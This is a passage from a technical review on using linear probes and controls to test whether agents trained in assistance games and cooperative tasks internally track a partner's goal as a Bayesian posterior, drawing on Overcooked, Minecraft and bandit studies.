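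Translation from the network to the Bayesian worked well by both measures. In the other direction, the outputs often differed noticeably, probably because the networks stored more than they needed. A Bayesian is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may be in different states, and then the Bayesian's state doesn't determine which of them to choose. The states of untrained networks often translated about as closely as those of trained ones. A large random recurrent network tends to map each history to a different state, from which a flexible translator can compute the belief. A close match between states is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs also match.

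Bandits and coin tosses are easy tasks, and agents trained only on reward do less well on harder ones. In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the same two-way comparison to six kinds of task. One was the Tiger problem, where there is a tiger behind one door (−100) and treasure behind another (+10), and the agent can listen for an unreliable hint (−1). Listening corresponds to a helper's option of asking. Kuo and colleagues compared an agent that learned everything from reward with a similar agent whose memory learned only to predict the next observation and reward.

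Both agents came close to the best possible return (total reward) in the easier versions, but the reward-only agent's memory matched the Bayesian's states less well. When the tiger moved and the hints were poor, only the predicting agent came close to the best return. In another task, one arm of a bandit gave little reward but revealed which other arm was best. The reward-only agent learned to pull that arm but didn't consistently use the information. An agent can therefore learn to seek information before it learns to retain and use it. The results also mean that a posterior in a policy trained with a prediction loss may come more from that loss than from the reward.

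### What a policy can afford to forget

An agent usually needs less than the full posterior. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action and tracked how many bits of information their hidden states carried about the correct belief. In one task, a sign at the start of a T-shaped maze shows which way to turn at the far end. Information about the relevant belief rose during training, and in a maze with a corridor of length 50, no network with less than 5 bits of it achieved the maximum return. Lambrechts and colleagues then added variables that drifted at random and had no bearing on the reward. Information about these fell during training and kept falling long after the policy was optimal. But with four such variables, the hidden state still carried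 more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them.

In the kitchen example, the helper should serve a dish only when its probability is above 0.9, so the best immediate action at both 0.6 and 0.8 is to ask. If asking ends the episode, a policy loses no reward by storing both beliefs as "not sure yet". The difference can matter if the partner moves again before the helper decides. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and all the remaining probability is on B. After two more steps to the left, 0.6 becomes 0.82 and the helper should still ask, while 0.8 becomes 0.93 and it should serve A. A policy must therefore keep the two beliefs distinct to act correctly in both cases.

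Even when more evidence will come later, the policy doesn't always need the full posterior. Suppose the helper always decides after exactly four moves. It should then serve A after four lefts, serve C after four rights, and ask after any mixture. To do this perfectly, it only has to remember whether it has seen lefts, rights or both. Three lefts and a right give a posterior of (0.56, 0.43, 0.01), and two of each give (0.13, 0.74, 0.13), but an optimal policy can treat these histories as the same. An experimenter who probed it for graded beliefs might find very little, even though it played optimally. If the helper decided after eight moves instead, the policy would need something closer to a count. Four more lefts would bring the probability of A to 0.93 after three lefts and a right, but only to 0.63 after two of each.

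The example also shows how small the reward for inference can be. The table compares a helper that always asks with one that makes the best use of four moves.

| β | Payoff from asking | Always ask | Best use of the evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.638 | 0.138 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.904 | 0.104 |

In the first row, a perfect Bayesian earns less than 1 per cent more than a helper that ignores its partner, so training would probably produce a policy that asks every time. Increasing the penalty for asking or making the partner more reliable raises this advantage more than twentyfold. Neither change makes the graded posterior necessary, because the same three memory states are enough in every row.

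For more complicated tasks, theory can sometimes identify what information a policy must keep. For problems with two actions, outcomes on a plane, and a penalty that grows with the squared distance from a goal, *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability* (2026) derives a set of statistics that preserves the difference in penalty between the actions for every possible goal. Where such a result exists, these statistics are a fairer target for a probe than the whole posterior.

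### What Overcooked agents learned about their partners

Mon-Williams and colleagues varied their agents' reason to model a partner and looked for the effect inside the agents' networks. The agents worked in five small kitchens with partners that could either prepare ingredients or serve soup. Each partner had its own speed at each job, set by how many time steps it had to wait between actions. The agent could decide at any moment which job its partner did, so it benefited from finding out what the partner was good at. The agent's network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), learned from the shared reward using PPO. The partners had separate, fixed networks.

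Three other agents served as comparisons. One had no memory, one trained with a single partner, and the third, the "non-influential" agent, trained with the full range of partners but could not choose their jobs. In tests with new partners, the main agent earned more reward than the memoryless and single-partner agents. Its partners also spent more of their time on the job they did faster.

Mon-Williams and colleagues then ran each recurrent agent with 46 different partners and fitted linear probes to predict a partner's speed from the agent's hidden states. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes fitted to random numbers. Accuracy rose over the episode for all three recurrent agents. It was highest for the main agent and lowest for the non-influential one, which scored below even the agent trained with a single partner.

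That ranking suggests that being able to use the information mattered more than having met many partners. The comparison is imperfect because a schedule decided which job the non-influential agent's partner did, so the two agents saw different evidence. The single-partner result also calls for caution, because that agent had no reason to learn about speeds it had never encountered, yet they could be read from its hidden states to some extent. A recurrent network's memory reflects what has happened in the episode, and a fast partner changes what happens in the kitchen. The probes' training and test episodes also involved the same 46 partners, so the results don't show that a probe could read the speed of a partner it had not been fitted on.

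In a second experiment, the partner could change partway through an episode. The 600-step test episodes began with a partner that was faster at preparing ingredients and switched after 300 steps to one that was faster at serving. The rate of soup delivery recovered after the switch, and the agent moved its new partner mostly to serving. In a two-dimensional plot, the agent's hidden states also moved to the region they normally occupied with that kind of partner. The agent was therefore updating its memory as new evidence came in.

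A third experiment used "blind" agents, which could perceive only their own square, their orientation and what they were holding. The partners now differed in how often they acted at random. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for an agent without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues report no probe results for these agents, so the evidence is purely behavioural. It shows that memory and varied training were useful, but a blind agent could have succeeded with a simple rule, such as doing more work when ingredients stop arriving.

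The study decodes partners' abilities, not their goals. Every partner was working towards soup, and in the main experiment the agent chose the partner's current job, so there was no hidden goal to infer. The probes predicted partners' speeds but did not test how certain the agent was of them. The study does show that ordinary reward can lead a network to store hidden facts about a partner in its memory, and that it stores more of them when its choices depend on them. It remains to be tested whether a network would also store a partner's goals, and whether it would do so as a posterior.

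### When reward fails to teach the hidden state

Training on a task that requires memory doesn't always teach an agent to use it. Allchin (2026) studied this problem in *When Does Reward Teach State?* using finite automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read symbols. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state records whether the number of ones so far is even. The agent picks about half of the symbols, and the rest are random. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, and it earns a reward only if the machine finishes in the right state. The visible history determines the state, so the agent has no uncertainty to represent, and Allchin says explicitly that this is not belief tracking. But an agent that tracks a posterior must also keep updating what it remembers, so the reasons for failure are relevant to belief tracking too.

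Allchin measured reward as a share of the best achievable, and state tracking by how much a linear probe outperformed always guessing the most common state. With a weak learning algorithm, agents on the parity task scored 0.66, about the same as random play (0.67), and the probe's advantage was only 0.01. With PPO, the score rose to about 0.80 and the advantage to as much as 0.20. When trained for five times as long, agents using the weak algorithm solved a task based on remainders after division by three, but did no better on parity. The networks had enough capacity, since a GRU trained directly on the correct states learned to track them perfectly.

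Whether agents learned the state also depended on the structure of the task. In a parity machine, no symbol ever merges two different states, so the agent can never forget an earlier symbol without losing track. A machine that only records the last symbol also has two states, but each new symbol makes the earlier ones irrelevant. Allchin generated 153 new automata and trained agents on each. Agents failed to learn the state in 86 of the 103 automata that never merge states, and in 20 of the other 50. Most of these failures came with poor reward, and the agents reached 85 per cent of the best score in only 2 of the 106. High reward without learning the state is therefore possible but was rare in these tasks. The opposite happened in a task that rewarded ending on the sequence 1000, where the probe read the state well but the agents earned only 41 per cent of the achievable reward.

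One possible explanation is that randomness hides the effect of early choices. In the parity task, a single random symbol later on makes both outcomes equally likely, so the final reward carries no information about what the agent did before. Inferring a fixed goal should be easier, because nothing the partner does later changes which dish was right. As in parity, though, nothing resets the posterior, so each left or right keeps counting toward the odds. More informative observations helped on one of the harder counting tasks. When an extra signal revealed the state on a tenth of the steps, the probe's advantage was 0.38, compared with 0.14 when the signal was noise. Also training the network to predict the signal raised the advantage to 0.47.

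The PPO helpers that learned to leave blocks alone in the Minecraft game failed in a similar way. The recurrent one built 0.0 per cent of the goal house in tests, and the simulated human needed about as many actions with it (203) as alone (200). Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that PPO had to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward. A helper that never builds earns the same reward whatever it believes, so this one may not have held any belief about the goal. If a probe recovered information about the house from its activations, that information could simply reflect the blocks in view.

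AssistanceZero, the successful helper in the same study, has a separate output trained to predict the true goal house block by block. A search procedure uses these predictions to estimate how much reward each possible action would bring. This helper built 27.0 per cent of the house and cut the human's actions to 158. The designers built in the goal estimate, so no probe is needed to find it, but it is less clear whether the helper's actions depend on it. With the search switched off during testing, the part of the network that proposes actions did just as well alone (27.3 per cent). That part had learned to imitate the results of the search, so it may rely on the same stored information about the goal, or it may have picked up habits that lead to the same actions.

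PPO with a recurrent network can produce a useful helper when the game is smaller. Chan and colleagues trained one to assist simulated people over 50 rounds of a four-armed bandit. One type of simulated person repeated a choice that had just been rewarded and switched after one that hadn't. With help, this person's expected loss was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy tested. Chan and colleagues did not examine the network's activations, but a helper like this is a much better subject for probing than one that does nothing, because its success depends on interpreting its partner.

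### Designing a task that needs a belief

Training should include many goals and pair the same surroundings with different goals. In *CooT* (2025), the environment stays fixed while each partner follows its own hidden reward function, so the agent can adapt only by learning from what the partner does. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that training sequence models against diverse players led the models to work out good responses within an episode. It also helps to vary how partners pursue each goal. If every partner who wants dish A starts in the same corner, the policy can learn to infer the goal from that corner and ignore everything the partner does afterward.

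The partner's actions also have to reveal enough about the goal. Chan and colleagues proved that if a helper picks a wrong option out of $N$ with probability at most $f$, the human's actions must carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits of information about the best option. For four options and a 10 per cent error rate, that is 0.8 bits. In their simulations, helpers did better with people whose first few choices were more informative.

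Evidence about the partner's goal should arrive over time and then disappear from view. If the current scene contains all the evidence, a network can recompute its goal estimate at every step and never has to store one. The Minecraft game is weak here because the blocks a person has placed stay where they are, so a helper can infer a good deal about the goal from the current scene. Removing the recurrent memory from the PPO helper slightly improved its result, from 0.0 to 2.2 per cent of the house. In the kitchen, the helper sees only the partner's latest move, so it must remember the earlier ones.

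The right action should depend on the belief often enough and strongly enough to affect the reward. An experimenter can check this before training by comparing the best possible return with the best return available to a helper that ignores its partner, as in the table above. A second comparison, with a helper that remembers only a crude summary, shows whether the task rewards graded beliefs. Varying the moment of decision between episodes helps, because the policy then needs a usable estimate at every step. Small details of the task can remove the incentive to hold a belief. Mon-Williams and colleagues found that if their agent worked too fast, it learned a policy that ignored its partner, presumably because it could do most of the work itself. After training, the policy should earn a return well above that of a helper that ignores its partner. Otherwise, it has not learned to use the evidence.

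Finally, the policy and its partner should be separate networks. If one network plays both roles, it receives the goal as an input when it plays the partner, which gives it a reason to represent goals that has nothing to do with inference. A probe might pick up those representations when the same network plays the helper. It is also better to keep the partner's network fixed, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their simulated human. If the partner is still learning, its behavior changes during training, and a posterior that was correct earlier may become wrong.

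## Fitting linear probes for the partner's goal, and the controls they need

Once a policy has been trained on a task where tracking its partner's goal helps, an experimenter can use a linear probe to look for that goal in the network's activations. Probes are easy to fit and usually find something, so most of the work is ruling out uninteresting explanations for their success.

### Recording activations and choosing a target

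The experimenter freezes the policy's weights, runs it for many new episodes with partners whose goals are known, and saves the activations at every timestep and layer. Each saved vector $h$ is labeled with the partner's true goal and the reference posterior at that moment. Fitting a separate probe for each layer shows where the goal is easiest to read, and fitting one for each timestep shows whether accuracy grows as evidence arrives. In a recurrent network, the hidden state is the natural place to record. For language models playing games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses activations from the last position of the prompt, because anything that affects the model's next choice has to be present there.

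The probe's target can be the true goal or the reference posterior. When the true goal is unknown, researchers use a stand-in, such as the other agent's next action or its final location. The best stand-in depends on the task. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent separate modules for predicting its opponents' actions, their observations, future states of the game, and its own future rewards. The agent learned how much weight to give each module, and the weights differed between environments. The opponent's next move matters most in rock-paper-scissors, while later positions matter more in chess.

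In assistance games, future events have another weakness as stand-ins for the partner's goal, because the helper affects them. If the helper serves dish A, the partner ends up with dish A regardless of which dish it wanted.

### Fitting the probe

For a choice among goals, the standard probe is softmax regression, which is logistic regression for more than two options. It has a weight vector $w_g$ and a constant $c_g$ for each goal, and turns an activation vector into probabilities:

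$$q(g\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_g^\top h+c_g)}{\sum_{g'}\exp(w_{g'}^\top h+c_{g'})}.$$

If $g_i$ is the true goal in record $i$, the experimenter chooses the weights that minimise the log loss plus a penalty on large weights:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q(g_i\mid h_i)+\lambda\sum_g\lVert w_g\rVert^2.$$

The penalty stops the probe from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset. Its strength can also affect whether the policy's behavior depends on the fitted directions, which only an intervention can test. To use the reference posterior $b_i$ as the target instead of $g_i$, the experimenter replaces $\log q(g_i\mid h_i)$ with $\sum_g b_i(g)\log q(g\mid h_i)$.

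Ridge regression suits a numerical target $y_i$, such as the logarithm of the odds of dish A against dish C. It minimises

$$\sum_i \omega_i\,(w^\top h_i+c-y_i)^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where $\omega_i$ is the weight of each record. *MotionMEM* (2026), a study of memory in robot policies, uses ridge regression for categories too. It fits one regression per category, with a target of 1 for members and 0 for the rest, and predicts the category with the largest output. Each record's weight is one divided by the number of records from its episode, so long episodes don't dominate.

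### Testing on new episodes and partners

Neighbouring timesteps have similar activations and the same goal. If the experimenter splits them between the fitting and test data, the probe can score well by recognising the episode. *MotionMEM* therefore splits its data by whole episodes into five parts, fits on four and tests on the fifth, and chooses the penalty using only the fitting parts. The experimenter should also test a goal probe on partners absent from the fitting data. If the slowest partner in the recordings usually wanted dish A, the probe could learn to detect slowness instead of the goal.

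It also helps to score the probe separately on moments when the partner is out of sight, since a good result there cannot come from the current view. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* applies the same idea in training, giving more weight to these moments in its module for predicting the partner's location.

Accuracy means little without the score of a constant guess. Allchin uses a recovery score,

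$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{majority}}{1-\text{majority}},$$

where "majority" is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer. If half of the partners want dish A and a probe is right 70 per cent of the time, its recovery is $(0.7-0.5)/(1-0.5)=0.4$. If the three dishes are equally common, the same accuracy gives a recovery of 0.55.

A perfect score was possible in Allchin's tasks because the visible history determined the hidden state, but a partner's actions seldom determine its goal. In the kitchen example with equal priors and $\beta=1$, an ideal observer who has seen four moves names the right dish only 74 per cent of the time, which is a recovery of 0.62. A probe with 65 per cent accuracy has a recovery of 0.48, which is 77 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing. For goals, it makes sense to replace the 1 in the denominator of the recovery formula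 with the ideal observer's accuracy.

For numerical targets the usual score is $R^2$, which is negative on new data if the probe predicts worse than a constant equal to the average. *SkyNet* (2026) reports a negative $R^2$ for probes that predict the total value of the opponent's hidden cards from the internal state of a standard agent trained on a card game. The $R^2$ was positive, at 0.168, only in a version of the agent with extra outputs trained to predict hidden information.

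The choice of episodes also matters, because a policy's own behaviour may keep it in a narrow range of situations, where a probe can do well by recognising the situation. Allchin therefore repeated the probes on episodes of random play. They failed again on 102 of the 106 automata whose state the original probes had failed to recover.

### Whose probability the probe reports

Suppose a probe reports a 70 per cent chance of dish A, and in such cases the partner wants A 70 per cent of the time. It is tempting to conclude that the policy is 70 per cent sure. That conclusion doesn't follow, because of what the log loss rewards. For any probe $q$ that receives only the activations, the expected loss is

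$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(g\mid h)\right]=H(g\mid h)+\mathbb{E}_h\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid h)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the activations are known, and the probe cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when $q(g\mid h)$ equals $P(g\mid h)$. An ideal probe therefore outputs the frequency of each goal among recorded episodes with those activations. An experimenter can infer these frequencies from the network, but the network itself may hold different probabilities or none.

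In a hypothetical kitchen with only two equally common dishes, A and C, partners who want A go left 70 per cent of the time, and those who want C go left 30 per cent of the time. After one move left, the correct probability that the partner wants A is 70 per cent. A probe can learn to output this figure without any policy if it is trained on the partner's latest move instead of the activations.

The policy might instead hold a belief but count each move three times. After one move left, its own probability for A is then $0.7^3/(0.7^3+0.3^3)$, or 93 per cent. If the network stores this belief as log-odds, the probe multiplies the log-odds by one third and again outputs 70 per cent. The probe has corrected the policy's overconfidence, so the belief looks well calibrated to the experimenter.

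The figure can also change while the network stays the same. If the experimenter records episodes in which A is three times as common as C, a new probe trained on them will give 88 per cent after one left move, whatever the policy's own estimate is.

A probe trained on the reference posterior instead of the true goal has the same problem, because it still estimates $P(g\mid h)$. Among episodes with the same activations, the average reference posterior equals the share of episodes in which each goal was the true one, so the two targets give the same expected loss for every probe. Using the reference posterior does make the fit less noisy.

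Calibration scores cannot settle the question either. They compare the stated probabilities with how often each goal turns out to be true, so a forecast that always repeats the base rates is perfectly calibrated. The table uses the kitchen example again, with three equally common dishes and $\beta=1$, to show what an ideal probe would output for four networks that retain different information about four moves.

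| What the network stores | Reported probability of A after three lefts and then a right | Accuracy after four moves | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 33% | 1.58 |
| The latest move | 0.08 | 59% | 1.27 |
| Whether the moves were all left, all right or mixed | 0.24 | 69% | 1.02 |
| The number of lefts | 0.56 | 74% | 0.80 |

All four probes are perfectly calibrated. Log loss is a more useful score than calibration alone because it also rewards information, and so it distinguishes the probes. The last probe reproduces the reference posterior exactly, although the network holds only a count, because the probe does the Bayesian arithmetic itself. The logarithm of the posterior is a weighted sum of the numbers of lefts and rights, plus constants, and softmax regression can learn such a sum.

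The same reasoning applies to how a probe's output changes over time. Sobotka and colleagues had language models play a repeated game against an opponent of one of two types and fitted probes for the opponent's type. After each round, they compared the change in the probe's log-odds with the change that Bayes' rule required. The two correlated well at first, but by round 10 the correlation had fallen below half its initial value, and the probe's log-odds changed less than Bayes' rule required. Sobotka and colleagues interpret this as the models' beliefs drifting away from Bayesian updating. It could also be that later evidence was harder to decode linearly from the activations, which should also make the probe's log-odds change less.

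The policy's choices can help to recover its own probability scale. The kitchen helper should switch from asking to serving at a probability of 0.9, so the experimenter can check the probe's output when the helper switches. If the helper serves dish B when the probe gives B a probability of 0.54, it may be far more confident than the probe suggests, as it would be if it had learned from partners with a $\beta$ of 3. Or it may be following a crude rule such as "serve B after any mixture of moves". Behaviour can therefore show that the probe's figure isn't guiding the policy, but it won't always show what is guiding it.

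### Three agents and three landmarks

*Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022) extends a 2018 workshop paper from the University of Tartu, an early study of this kind. Three agents in a two-dimensional space earned more when each of three landmarks had an agent close to it and nobody collided. They could not communicate, so each had to choose a landmark that the others would leave free. The agents trained together for 100,000 episodes with multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG), which uses information about all agents during training but lets each act on its own observations afterwards. Each agent's network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory.

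The researchers then froze the networks and recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 timesteps each. For each timestep, they fitted a separate linear probe to predict from one agent's activations which landmark another agent would cover at the end of the episode. They tested the probes on held-out episodes.

The first results looked better than they were because the agents had developed favourite landmarks. One agent ended at the same landmark in 99 per cent of episodes, so a probe could reach 99 per cent accuracy by always giving the same answer, and its recovery would be zero. The researchers therefore trained new agents and randomised their order in one another's observations in every episode, so that they could not form fixed expectations about particular partners.

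With these agents, probes on the first hidden layer were right 55 to 80 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance, which is a recovery of about 0.33 to 0.70. Their accuracy rose as the episode went on. Probes on the second layer were less accurate, and probes on the agent's raw observations or actions stayed close to chance. Since the first layer gets all its information from the observations, it must have made the partner's goal easier to decode linearly. The positions of agents and landmarks determine which agent is closest to which landmark, but a linear probe cannot compute distances from coordinates.

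It is less clear how much of this is a model of intentions. Accuracy was above chance from the first timestep, before any agent had moved. The study suggests that the network may simply have treated each agent's nearest landmark as its destination. A hidden layer with random weights also combines coordinates in nonlinear ways, so an untrained network would have been a useful further comparison. The probe's target was where the other agent ended up, which depends partly on what the agent under study did.

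The researchers also tested whether the agents could adapt, by pairing each with two partners that always went to fixed landmarks. The agents trained in the standard way covered all three landmarks in 55 per cent of episodes with their usual partners, but in only 31 per cent with the fixed ones. That 31 per cent is an average of very good results when the free landmark was their favourite and bad results when it was their least favourite. The agents trained in random order, which were used for the main probe results, barely changed, going from 43 to 40 per cent. The study reports no probe results for the new pairings, so it isn't known whether a probe fitted with familiar partners would still have worked.

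### Subgoals in sequence models

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* studied latent subgoals using simulated agents that crossed a small grid, stepping on coloured squares in an order set by their task. Each task was a sequence of three subgoals drawn from a set of four, and each subgoal was to visit two particular colours one after the other. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the agents' next actions and observations without subgoal labels, then fitted a softmax probe for the current subgoal at each layer.

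The probability the probe gave the correct subgoal rose as the agent moved, and the study describes this as an internal belief distribution. But any well-calibrated probe will behave this way if the activations hold more of the evidence later on. Accuracy rose from 30 per cent to about 50 per cent across the layers, which, with four equally common subgoals, is a rise in recovery from about 0.07 to 0.33. The early layers are a rough baseline because they are close to the raw input. The improvement in the middle of the network suggests that the transformer combined evidence from the record instead of just passing on what was in view.

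This model also differs from a helper with a partner because it learned to produce the next action of the agent it observed. The subgoal that explains the agent's behaviour therefore also determines the model's output. A probe cannot distinguish what the agent wants from what the model should output next when the two always agree.

### Baselines without the trained network

The simplest control is a probe of the same kind fitted to the policy's observations instead of its activations. If the policy has memory, this baseline should receive the whole observation history, because the network has received it too. If the baseline does as well as the probe on activations, the experimenter has no evidence that the network computed anything about the goal.

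Sobotka and colleagues ran this control on Llama 3.1 70B. Their baseline received all past actions and payoffs, the payoff table, and, where relevant, descriptions of the two possible opponent types. It nearly matched the probe in estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which is close to a simple count. It identified the opponent's type only at chance, while the probe did well above that. The candidate strategies changed from game to game, so finding the type meant comparing the opponent's record with that game's strategies, which a weighted sum of the inputs can't do.

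The original kitchen task would fail this control, because a probe on the counts of lefts and rights gives the exact posterior. One remedy is to randomly swap the ingredients for A and C between the two sides and let the helper see the layout. A move to the left then favours A in half of the episodes and C in the other half. A linear probe on the layout and the moves can't beat chance, because neither is informative without the other. If a probe on the trained network succeeds, the network must have combined them.

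The policy may encode the partner's goal because of its structure rather than its training. Random recurrent networks also mix their inputs, so the experimenter should fit the same probe to an untrained copy of the policy, run on the same episodes. Mikulik and colleagues and *Markovian Circuit Tracing* both found that untrained networks did about as well as trained ones, so this control is demanding. The difference in probe performance between the two networks indicates what training contributed. If it is close to zero, the trained network may still use the information, but the probe provides no evidence that it does.

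### Control tasks and shuffled labels

A probe with enough freedom can learn a task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed measuring this freedom with a control task. They first trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict the tags. Because the tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe can only succeed by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between accuracy on parts of speech and accuracy on random tags selectivity.

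A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Without the control, the two probes would look almost the same. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. The first layer gave slightly better accuracy than the second (97.2 against 96.6), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first. Low selectivity means that we cannot tell what the probe relied on, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it. It doesn't prove that the information is missing.

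*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because they always give a word the same tag, whereas in the real task a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best way to solve the control is therefore to memorise each word's tag, and a probe's success at that may be a poor guide to how it handles the real task. A goal probe would have the same problem if its control task gave each kitchen layout a fixed random goal, because real goals vary within a layout.

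Shuffling the real labels within groups comes closer to the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predicted whether a model's state at some point in its reasoning would lead it to the right answer. Earlier points succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only how far the reasoning had got. One control gave every state at a given position the same random label, to measure how well a probe could exploit position alone. A second shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so they had detected information beyond position.

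Timesteps cause the same problem for goal probes. If partners who want dish B take longer, a late timestep hints at their goal. The experimenter can swap the goal labels between whole episodes that have the same layout and length, then fit and test the probe again. Its accuracy should fall to that of a guess based on layout and length. If it stays higher, information has probably leaked between the fitting and test data.

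Another approach includes how much data a probe needs in its score. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the version used by Sobotka and colleagues, a probe fitted on the labels sent so far predicts the next block, and worse predictions require more bits. A probe that needs a lot of data to predict well therefore scores badly. Sending the opponent's type took 1.85 times fewer bits with the activations of Llama 3.1 70B than without them, and 1.20 times fewer with those of the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

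When a linear probe fails, a nonlinear one can show whether the information is present in a less accessible form. Sobotka and colleagues found that their linear probe's accuracy fell when identifying the opponent took more steps of reasoning. A probe with two hidden layers showed the same decline, so the use of a linear probe was not the main cause.

### The policy's own plan

The policy's plans depend on what it has learned about its partner, so a probe for the partner's goal may pick up the policy's own plan instead. In the Tartu study, probes were best at reading the agent's own landmark. If the three agents always ended at different landmarks, knowing one agent's target would raise the chance of guessing another's from a third to a half. This could explain much of the 55 per cent accuracy at the low end of the reported range, but not the 80 per cent at the high end.

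One way to control for the plan is to compare only moments when the policy is about to take the same action. In the kitchen, the helper should ask after three lefts and a right, when the probability of A is 0.56, and also after two lefts and two rights, when it is 0.13. If the probe separates these cases, the choice of action can't be the reason. The policy might still be closer to serving A in the first case, so it is better to also match the probabilities the policy gives to each action.

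One can also fit a second probe for the policy's next action and compare the layers where each probe succeeds. Sobotka and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 70B the opponent's type became much easier to read around layer 30, while the model's next action became easier to read in layers 35 to 40. That order suggests the model inferred the type before choosing an action, though they acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational.

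Shared parameters make the confusion worse. The Tartu researchers also trained a version in which one network controlled all three agents. Such a network can predict the others by computing where it would go in their place, so a probe may pick up a general computation about targets that depends little on the partner's behaviour. The experimenter can test for this by replacing the partner with a scripted one that pursues the same goals in another way. If the probe decodes an inference from the partner's actions, its output should change as the new actions come in, whereas output that keeps matching what the network itself would have done reflects the network's own habits.

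### Evidence from assistance games

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a probe to a policy trained in an assistance game and tested it for a graded posterior over the human's goal. In the closest research, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give their robot a posterior computed by Bayes' rule, so there is no learned belief to probe for. Mon-Williams and colleagues probed ordinary trained agents, but for their partners' abilities rather than their goals.

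AssistanceZero, the Minecraft helper of Laidlaw and colleagues, is the closest case because it has a separate output for predicting the human's goal, trained with log loss as a probe would be. Unlike fitting a probe, training this output also changed the network's shared layers. Finding goal information in those layers would therefore show that the training worked, but would be little evidence of what reward alone produces. The output tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from its earlier predictions.

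The output's block-by-block form also limits what it can express. Suppose the human is equally likely to want a house entirely of stone or one entirely of wood. The output would give each material a probability of one half at every location, as it would if the human chose each block by tossing a coin. A helper should act very differently in the two cases, because seeing one stone block lets it infer the others only if the whole house is one material. The network's memory might still hold this distinction, and a probe for the type of house could test whether it does.

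The PPO helpers in the same study had no output for the goal, so they would be a cleaner test of what reward produces. But even the best of them, which got extra encouragement to place correct blocks, built only 7.2 per cent of the house. Chan and colleagues' bandit helper is more promising because it learned to be useful from reward alone and had only four arms to choose from. An experimenter could compute or closely approximate the posterior over the best arm from the rule each simulated person followed, then apply every control described here.

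## Testing for a graded posterior: the geometry of belief states

A goal probe can succeed on a network that stores only the most likely goal, so a test for a posterior has to examine the activations when the evidence is weak or mixed. With three dishes, the possible posteriors form a triangle, called a simplex, whose corners represent certainty about one dish and whose centre represents equal probability for all three. If a network stores the posterior linearly, a single affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) sends the activations for every history to the correct point in this triangle, including points far from any corner.

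A network that stored only its best guess would produce three clusters instead. In the kitchen example with $\beta = 1$, the probability of dish A is 0.59 after one left move and 0.91 after four, but both histories would land in the same cluster. A high $R^2$ does not rule this out, because across all four-move histories, an affine map given only the best guess accounts for 85 per cent of the variance in the reference posterior. The experimenter should also compute $R^2$ among histories with the same most likely dish, where the best guess explains none of the variance.

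A network can also hold all the information and still fit the triangle badly. After four moves, a softmax probe can give the exact posterior from the number of lefts alone. An affine map of that number has an $R^2$ of only 0.73, and it recovers nothing about dish B, whose probability rises and then falls as the number of lefts grows. An affine fit is a stricter test of form than a softmax probe, but a network that fails it may still have a graded belief. It might store the log-odds or hold the belief on a curved surface, so it makes sense to fit the log-odds as well.

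### The update rule and its linear predictions

Most of the research on belief geometry uses hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. Let $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ be the probability that a source in state $i$ emits symbol $x$ and moves to state $j$. If the row vector $b$ holds the current probability of each state, then $b_i T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the joint probability that the source was in $i$, emitted $x$ and moved to $j$. Adding these up over $i$ gives the vector $bT^{(x)}$, and adding up its entries gives the total probability of seeing $x$. By Bayes' rule, the new belief is the ratio of the two:

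$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones.

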